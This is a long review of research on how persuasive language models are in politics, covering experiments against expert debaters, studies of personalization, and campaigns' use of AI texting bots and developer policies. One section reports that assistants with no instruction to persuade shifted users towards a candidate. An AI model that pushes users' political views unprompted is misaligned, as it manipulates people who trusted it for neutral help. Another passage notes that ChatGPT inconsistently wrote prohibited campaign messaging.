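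These scores can mislead because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree, so the change of mind could produce the call to action rather than the reverse. A score from 1 to 5 for the use of evidence is also a cruder measure than a count of claims. The two studies took place in different countries, and the *Science* study covered 707 issues while the other covered two, so the *Science* result is the better guide to what works on average for the models it covered. A campaign would still have to test the prompt on its own model, because a strategy that makes one model more persuasive can nearly halve the effect of another.

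### Against debaters and canvassers

None of these experiments used human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a platform that matched participants in real time with either a human persuader or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not learn which they were talking to. They rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject, so the estimates exclude any effect of chatting itself. All six models received the information prompt.

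The researchers tried to give the AI strong human competition. They started with 132 ordinary people from an online panel, then ran a four-round tournament to find skilled persuaders, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The 87 who went on to compete against the AI could win up to £1,000. They also earned an average of about £8 per conversation, depending on how close their persuasive effect came to the AI's.

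The next group was 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by voting for those on which they expected to be most persuasive, and did about eight hours of paid research. In a later experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

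| Persuaders | Number | Their effect, pp | AI's lead, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each of these leads is far too large to be due to chance. Skill clearly matters, since the debaters were nearly twice as effective as the ordinary panel members, but even the debaters were well behind the AIs. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the human group.

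Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, since an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders. The highest human estimate was 9.9 pp, four points below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, which is sensible when each person has only a handful of conversations but makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's by a conventional test. Chance alone would produce about 16 if humans and the AI were equally persuasive, so there is no sign of a human who could match the AI.

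Coaching did not close the gap either. The researchers invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could question the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their estimated persuasiveness rose by 1.0 pp, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The gap shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp when the analysis compared each group only with the AI in its own experiment.

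The results apply to written conversations between strangers, a format that suits a language model better than a canvasser. The platform stopped everyone from pasting text and stopped humans from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but real campaign staff could use prepared answers. A politician or a friend might be more persuasive than a stranger, but the experiments included neither.

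### What the tie with debaters shows

The AI also wrote longer messages than the debaters, and much faster than any human could. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the coaching experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to human speed and length. It waited 92 seconds on average before replying, and the researchers adjusted the word target in its prompt each day so that its messages averaged about as long as the debaters'.

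When the AI was restricted to a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world, disappeared. The difference was 0.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), so either side could still have a small advantage. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, even though people stayed in conversation with both for the same number of turns. This is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write and how quickly.

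The paper also argues that speed matters because it lets the AI fit in more factual claims. Several findings support this. The restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

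But this explanation does not fit the tie well. The debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Dropping from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp for each halving. At that rate, if the number of claims were all that mattered, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 pp, which is well outside the interval for the actual difference.

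Either something besides claims must have helped the debaters persuade people, or the restriction must have hurt the AI in other ways. The second is plausible because the researchers changed length and delay together. A 92-second wait gives people time to think of objections or lose interest, and a model limited to about 50 words may drop the explanation that makes a fact convincing. The researchers' statistical model also provides weak evidence that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. With the restricted AI included, it estimates that humans are 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

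The evidence suggests that models persuade partly through the volume of claims they make, but it doesn't establish whether people respond to the individual facts, to the impression that one side has a great many of them, or to the lack of time to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that more claims could work in several ways, for instance by raising the chance that one of them suits the reader. An experiment that varied length, delay and the number of claims separately could settle the question. The answer may matter little to a campaign, since it has no reason to slow its model down.

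### From opinions to donations

Changing a survey answer costs participants nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their last experiment. They chose a cause that favoured the human canvassers, recruiting 18 of them from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

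The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give (by 6.0 percentage points), but most of its advantage came from larger gifts, with donors giving 12.9 pence more on average. The researchers prompted it to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, because they had found in earlier work that dense factual argument, which shifts opinions, does less to make people act.

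The experiment shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey ratings to donations. The threefold advantage would not necessarily carry over to doorstep canvassing or requests for a monthly direct debit, though, because a pound that participants have only just received is easy to give away, and canvassers don't normally work by typing.

### Months later

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first of the *Science* experiments kept 36% of their original shift from one set of conversations and 42% from another. Lin's American participants kept about a third over a similar period. Much less of the shift remains after longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone from their experiments. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 answered the same questions again, typically ten months after the conversation.

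The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, no longer distinguishable from zero, which left the AI 1.5 pp ahead. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

The 1.9 pp that remained after ten months is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for so long. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that rapid, crowded messages produce especially shallow agreement. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the AI's lead remained when they adjusted for people who did not return.

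The timing of a conversation would matter a great deal to a campaign. A conversation held in the last month before a vote might keep a third or more of its effect by election day, while one held the previous winter might keep a seventh. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would add up or just restore the same temporary shift.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

All the models discussed so far were instructed to change someone's mind. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use an ordinary assistant with no such instructions, but its answers may still favour one side. For example, models picked Biden over Trump in a study by Potter and colleagues, and support shifted towards Biden among American voters who discussed the two candidates with models that weren't instructed to persuade them.

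Hackenburg and colleagues cite that result, along with an experiment by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots without a persuasive prompt, as evidence that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift political views. There is much less evidence for this than for persuasion by models instructed to persuade, and the effect of an ordinary conversation is probably smaller. The total effect could still matter, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and a political lean in a popular assistant would push many of them in the same direction.

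## Does fitting the argument to the person make it more persuasive?

In most experiments that measured changes of opinion, fitting the argument to the person added little or nothing to a language model's persuasiveness. The most precise estimate comes from the 2025 *Science* experiments, where personal data added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the effect of conversations that typically moved people by about 9 points. Some well-known studies appear to show much larger gains, but they either measured how persuasive people thought a message was or compared a personalized model with something other than the same model without personal data.

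Personalization can mean three things. A campaign can choose which of its finished ads to show each group of voters, such as Democrats or pensioners. It can have a model write a new message from a description of one person. Or a model can adapt its argument during a conversation to what the person has just said. Microtargeting usually means choosing or writing messages for very small groups or individuals.

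### Compared with what?

Suppose a campaign has two messages, and its voters are half Democrats and half Republicans. Message A moves Democrats by 5 percentage points (pp) and Republicans by 3 pp, while message B moves Democrats by 3 pp and Republicans by 5 pp. Sending everyone the same message gains 4 pp on average, and sending each party its better message gains 5 pp. An experiment that compared the targeted messages with no message would measure an effect of 5 pp, but targeting contributed only 1 pp of that.

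If message B instead moved Democrats by 4 pp and Republicans by 2 pp, targeting would not increase persuasion. The parties would still respond differently, but message A would be the better choice for both. Targeting helps only when different people have different best messages. It should therefore be compared with the best generic message, which a campaign that tests its ads would otherwise send to everyone.

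Ben Tappin and colleagues used this benchmark in 2022 to study how to choose among finished ads, as MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first took part in tests of video ads for an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a program to predict the best ad for a person with given characteristics. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the program's choice, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad or only basic information about the policy.

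Choosing each person's ad by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If that single ad moved people by 2 percentage points, targeting would add 1.4 points. Using up to four characteristics brought no further gain, possibly because smaller groups have fewer test respondents, which makes it harder to identify each group's best ad. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

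### Messages written for a personality

Language models make it easy to write a separate message for each person, and early studies of this were encouraging. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write ads and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits. The prompts were minimal, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In most of the studies, participants rated messages written for different traits, and the researchers checked whether extraverts, for example, preferred the message written for extraverts. Of 33 such effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

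The political messages were five speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to a different moral value. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave higher scores to the matching speech, but there was no such pattern for care or purity. None of these tests included a generic climate speech, so, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge, a matched speech may have scored higher only because the mismatched ones put people off.

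Their last study did compare personalized messages with generic ones, but only for consumer products. Each personalized ad was written for the participant's most pronounced trait. Among people rating their first ad, the personalized ad for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and those who saw it said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant. The generic ad was also a weak comparison, since the researchers picked it at random from five that ChatGPT had written when asked simply for a short ad.

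In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rephrase real political ads from Facebook in the UK for people high or low in openness, a personality trait that involves seeking out new experiences. Participants rated how persuasive ten ads were, from 1 to 5. The researchers defined the mismatch between a person and an ad as the absolute difference between the person's openness score and the ad's, each measured in standard deviations from its average.

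Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 for ChatGPT's ads and by 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 effect was not quite significant. The drop was 0.07 or 0.08 for the original ads, so matching helped them more than it helped the versions the models had rewritten for that purpose.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter in a close election. They estimate that removing a typical mismatch between ad and person would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But their simulation counts a person as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of the scale. A voter can find an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so the figure doesn't show how many people would change their opinion or vote.

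Telling people about the targeting may not do much to reduce its effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that personality-targeted ads kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them. Matz and colleagues likewise found that telling people an AI had written the ads for different personalities did not significantly change their preferences.

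### Tailored text against generic text

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead of ratings and used a stronger generic message. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans while they took a survey. Some people got a message based on one to nine facts about them, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a message based on false facts about them, a generic message that GPT-4 had written to be as persuasive as possible, or no message.

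| Effect on support, pp | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The tailored messages were on average 1.4 pp less persuasive than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23), although they appeared persuasive when compared with no message. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 pp worse to 0.8 pp better than generic messages, so any gain from tailoring is probably small. On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Messages tailored to nine facts about a reader were no more persuasive than messages tailored to one.

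A mismatched message is a poor benchmark. In the column for false facts, messages tailored to the wrong person did 3.1 percentage points worse than the generic message, so matched messages could beat mismatched ones even if matching added nothing.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position in a generic message, a message tailored to their background and views, or one of two types of six-turn conversation. In one type, it argued directly, with the participant's background in its prompt. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing their mind. Neutral participants got a randomly chosen side in the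 classroom experiment, but a programming error gave all those in the immigration experiment the case for more immigration.

Most of these treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 pp, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp. If so, they should have detected a gain like the 3 pp from conversation in the *Science* experiments. They may have found none because their conversations were shorter, lasting a few minutes at most.

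### What the 81% figure means

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for personalization in conversation. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute written debates on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

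People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50 out of 100 people finish a debate with a human above some point on the agreement scale, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or about 64 people out of 100, an increase of 14. If 20 out of 100 had finished above that point with a human, the same change in odds would bring the number to about 31.

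Salvi and colleagues also report that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812/2.812 is 0.644. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Part of this advantage arose because participants in the other groups tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, and so away from their opponent's.

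The 81.2% increase in the odds combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, which was not significant. Adding the data therefore raised the odds by about 49% (1.812/1.219). The article originally reported this difference as significant, with p = 0.04.

That was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) changed the p-value to 0.07 and gave an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. It also withdrew the statement that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it. Each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 participants, so the debates neither establish nor rule out a large benefit from personalization.

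*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats the misreading, citing the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive. The study personalizes the messages from every model it compares, so its design can't test that assumption.

### Personal data in the largest experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization much more thoroughly in the *Science* experiments. In the simplest method, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's prompt. In another, they trained the model further on successful conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine other facts about the participant, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

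In the most elaborate method, the persuading model produced 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The researchers randomized whether the reward model could use the personal data, so they could measure the effect of the data separately from the effect of picking replies.

Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The gain is real but less than 5% of the average effect of a conversation. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence added more than 2 pp. A campaign would probably gain more from improving its prompt than from buying data about voters.

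These results measure what a file on the person adds to a conversation, not the value of adapting during it, because the model could read the participant's replies with or without the file. Telling the model to draw out people's views before arguing worked less well than simply telling it to persuade, which suggests that deliberately collecting material for tailoring is not a good use of a short conversation.

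A November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues found weak evidence in the other direction. Participants' opinions moved further in conversations where the model asked more personal questions or tailored its messages more. Both relationships were only about a fifth to a third as strong as the one for calls to action, and here too cause and effect may be reversed, since people who are already being persuaded may answer personal questions more fully. A cleaner test would compare an ordinary conversation with an equally long one in which the model could not use the person's replies.

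### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. When Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one of the climate speeches, people still rated a matching speech as more persuasive, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would donate to the politician. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar split in two recent studies of charity appeals, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size still leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained.

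It is less clear whether better personal data would make tailored messages more persuasive. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no gain from tailoring, because they had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the facts that campaigns have. They agreed that better data or a different approach might produce a gain.

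The *Science* experiments partly answer the letter. None of the methods became much more persuasive by using a person's own explanation of their view, which should be more useful for changing that view than their age. But the experiments did not use personality profiles, and the studies that used them measured ratings or stated willingness to pay. A message tailored to a good psychological profile might still change opinions more than the best generic message does.

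The models may also have used the data poorly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may lack information about what narrow groups believe, or that its post-training may reduce each group to one typical opinion and produce stereotyped messages. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote in almost the same style with and without personal data, and they suspect that any benefit from the data came from raising different issues. Their prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so the choice of issue could matter more than in a conversation where the model can make dozens of claims.

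Even perfect data would help little if the same arguments work best for nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages moved different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. Argyle and colleagues likewise found few significant differences between their treatments when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. These similar responses are probably the main reason the gains from tailoring are so small, though Tappin's result shows that the pattern doesn't hold for every issue.

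### Long histories and memory

An assistant with memory may have months of conversations with a person to draw on, rather than the few facts a survey provides. Research from 2026 has begun to use such histories but has not yet measured their effect on political opinions. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses a person's history to predict which arguments will persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that remembers several years of dealings with one user. The agent keeps separate records of past discussions, the user's current trust, the strategies that have worked and how the user negotiates. The conversations can include a description of the user's vehicle, a subject far removed from political issues such as immigration.

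Memory could also make an assistant more persuasive by changing how people relate to it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of assistants that personalize their answers through memory or a survey, describes an earlier randomized trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. People whose chatbot had access to their previous conversations were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. People may give more weight to a friend's political views than to a stranger's, but all the persuasion experiments above used a model that participants had only just started using. Testing this would mean giving people the same assistant for months, with memory switched on for a random half of them, and then comparing how far it could move each group's views.

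## Do campaigns use these tools, and do the effects appear in real elections?

American campaigns used language models widely in 2026. Staff mostly used them for drafting and office work, but a growing number of campaigns also let a model exchange text messages with voters. How many votes this won is much less clear. Texting companies and their clients gave reporters counts of replies, not votes, and a rough calculation suggests that a typical texting campaign would change too few votes to be noticeable in the results.

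### Drafting, mostly in private

The best public record of campaigns' use of these tools is their spending disclosures. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, according to long extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Around 30 parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) also paid the company. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700, which is less than one video ad costs to produce in the Senate simulations by Hewitt and colleagues.

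Consultants told the Post that these disclosures understate how many candidates use AI. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of respondents said they used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier, mainly for internal tasks. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, said that people use it for emails, ad copy and scripts but don't announce it.

Push Digital Group, which works for Republicans, uses AI to create hundreds of variants of its clients' ads, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI sell ad-generating tools to progressives. Testing hundreds of variants on people is expensive. At $2.50 per respondent, the price in the Senate simulations, showing 300 variants to 1,000 people each would cost $750,000.

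Simulated voters would avoid most of that cost, but their use is hard to trace, because spending disclosures can list a subscription without showing how staff used it. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), which a trade magazine ran on the day of the November midterms, Allen Porter writes that they appeal to campaigns because a manager can ask a model the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think and get a convincing answer within minutes. Porter accepts that such a prediction may be useful, but fears that campaigns will gradually come to treat it as evidence from voters.

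### Text conversations with voters

The newest use, and the one closest to the persuasion experiments, is having a language model text with voters. A vendor gives the model campaign-approved material, such as the candidate's voting record and policy positions, and instructions on how to talk to voters. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, Wilson told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, and the model takes over when someone replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the model can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, and some campaigns also tell it to try to change people's minds. Ace Parsi, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI," used one in his campaign as a Democrat for Congress in West Virginia.

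Convos, one of the vendors, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it was roughly halfway to its target of more than 100 for the year. Its best-documented job was the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, for a group called Defend Our Courts that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Taylor's easy win is not evidence that the texts worked.

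Another vendor, Vector Political, gave NPR higher figures. Its partner Marty Santalucia said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of the texts sent. That 1% is compatible with the higher response rate if he counts only longer exchanges as conversations, or if the firm texts the same people repeatedly. All of these figures come from the firm that sells the product.

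Even a conversation that persuades nobody can be useful to a campaign. Convos reports which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, and campaigns use such information to shape later messages. The result is like a focus group of thousands, but it includes only the small minority of people who answer political texts, and other voters may not share their concerns.

### What the developers allow

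OpenAI's rules prohibit a chatbot that texts voters on a candidate's behalf, even if it tells them it is an AI, while Anthropic's appear to allow it. Both companies had stricter rules before the 2024 election. OpenAI didn't let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying because it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion." Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* also describes a ban on campaigning and lobbying.

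OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) sets out a narrower ban on "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which gives the details, campaigns may have ChatGPT summarize polls, brainstorm slogans or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails and texts, write messages for particular groups of voters (even if a person reviews each one), decide which voter should get which message, or run a public chatbot. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. OpenAI's examples don't mention message testing or simulated voters.

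Wilson finds the line arbitrary. OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT help a candidate work out a position on early-childhood education, for example, but not write the social media post that promotes it. OpenAI has also enforced the rules unevenly. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a 2023 Washington Post test in which ChatGPT readily wrote a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump.

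The Post tried again in the summer of 2026, asking ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran. It wrote several, but refused the same request some weeks later. It also wrote a donation email for a named candidate, then refused to write it again later that day. Two of the 39 candidates had stated in their filings that they used the subscription for advertising. In late October, OpenAI set up a "war room" to watch for misuse during the midterms (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

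Anthropic loosened its rules further. Its *Usage Policy Update* narrowed the blanket ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, after users complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research and political writing. The elections section of the current *Usage Policy* doesn't mention targeting. It prohibits automated messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin, and a separate rule requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. When the company tests how its models handle election requests, it counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request that the model should fulfil, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

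A campaign banned by one company can try another. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, while xAI had no clear election policy. A campaign can also run an open model on its own computers, where no developer monitors it. In 2024, a free model with 7 billion parameters wrote messages about as persuasive as those of much larger commercial models, so OpenAI's ban probably inconveniences a determined campaign without making its messages much less persuasive.

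State laws fill part of the gap. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. More than 30 states restrict political deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), but those laws don't cover text a chatbot writes about a candidate.

### Do voters punish campaigns for using AI?

Santalucia says his clients prefer not to go public, partly because they don't know how voters would react. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three studies of those reactions, conducted with more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024. In the first, 1,199 people judged examples of AI in internal campaign work, in voter outreach and in deception, such as fake videos of an opponent. They generally disliked AI in campaigns and were most critical of deception.

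The last study tested whether this dislike hurts a party that uses AI deceptively. The researchers randomly assigned 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents to read about deceptive AI use by the Democrats, deceptive AI use by the Republicans, or neither. Favorability towards the offending party did not fall significantly among either its supporters or its opponents. Learning about the deception did increase support for strict AI regulation, including a complete ban on AI development. Deceiving voters with AI therefore seems to do little harm to the party responsible, but it may lead to restrictions on other users and developers of AI.

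Reading about a party's conduct, as these participants did, is different from discovering that a volunteer who has been texting you is a program. Campaigns seem to expect some penalty. Consultants told the Post that they expect candidates to increasingly leave AI-generated ads to outside groups, as they already do with negative ads.

AI-generated campaign material may also lower people's confidence in elections. *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Labarre and Christoffersen, 2026) reports two surveys of about 1,000 Americans each, during and after the 2024 election. The more often people thought they saw AI-generated campaign material, the less confidence they had in the election results. Causation could run in either direction, since someone who already distrusts elections may be quicker to suspect that an ad is AI-generated.

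### From a million texts to 400 votes

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much outside them as some claim. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot. A campaign first has to get a voter's attention, which Simon considers the difficult part, and then change a view the voter may have held for years.

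A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these steps matter. Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters and 2% of them, or 20,000, are willing to talk. The model changes the votes of 5% of those who talk, or 1,000 people. If 40% of these changes last until election day, the campaign gains 400 votes, or one for every 2,500 people it texted.

The numbers are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but some could plausibly change more than others. The table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

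| Input | Starting value | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters willing to talk | 2% | 0.9% (180 votes) | 10% (2,000 votes) |
| Talkers who change their vote | 5% | 2% (160 votes) | 10% (800 votes) |
| Changes that last | 40% | 15% (150 votes) | 100% (1,000 votes) |

The low value for willingness to talk is Wisconsin's response rate, and the high value is the top of Santalucia's range. The values for changed votes loosely follow the shifts in Lin's candidate experiments, which ranged from 2 points in the United States to about 10 in Canada and Poland. Those shifts were measured on a rating scale, so the share of people who switch their vote could be much smaller. About 15% of the opinion shift remained after ten months in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and 100% would mean that none of it faded.

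Willingness to talk has the widest range, so it matters most, which supports Simon's emphasis on attention. A campaign can deal with fading by texting people shortly before the vote, and a better model might double the share who change their minds. Getting 10% of people to talk instead of 1% would help more than either, but it may be difficult because many voters already dislike political texts. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI is not best used to rescue "channels that people already hate."

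At the same invented rates, Wisconsin's 10,000 replies would have gained Taylor 200 votes, or 500 if the bot's effect did not fade in the few weeks before the election. These figures hold only if the people who replied were as open to persuasion as the paid participants in the experiments and would not have voted for Taylor without the texts.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Persuading a small share of the people contacted can still be worthwhile if each contact is cheap. Simon cites a separate paper by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people. The corresponding estimate for traditional campaign methods is $100.

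Such an estimate depends heavily on the response rate. In the invented example, a million texts persuade 1,000 people before any fading, so a cost of $48 to $75 per person means spending about 5 to 7.5 cents on each text and any conversation that follows. If the response rate drops from 2% to Wisconsin's 0.9%, the same spending persuades only 450 people, at $107 to $167 each, and the advantage over traditional methods disappears. Even at the 2% response rate, fading raises the cost to between $120 and $188 for each vote that lasts until election day.

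The cost estimate for traditional advertising is no more certain. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per net vote, twice the $100 in the other estimate, and that difference is larger than the estimated saving from using a model. These estimates make it plausible that campaigns will find persuasive chatbots worth trying, but they don't establish that chatbots win votes more cheaply than ads.

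### Would anyone notice an effect?

No effect has been visible in elections so far, but this is only weak evidence that there is none. Campaigns have only just begun to use these chatbots, and most of the companies' clients are secretive about it. If opposing campaigns both use a chatbot, their gains may partly cancel out, leaving the election result almost unchanged even though thousands of people have changed their minds.

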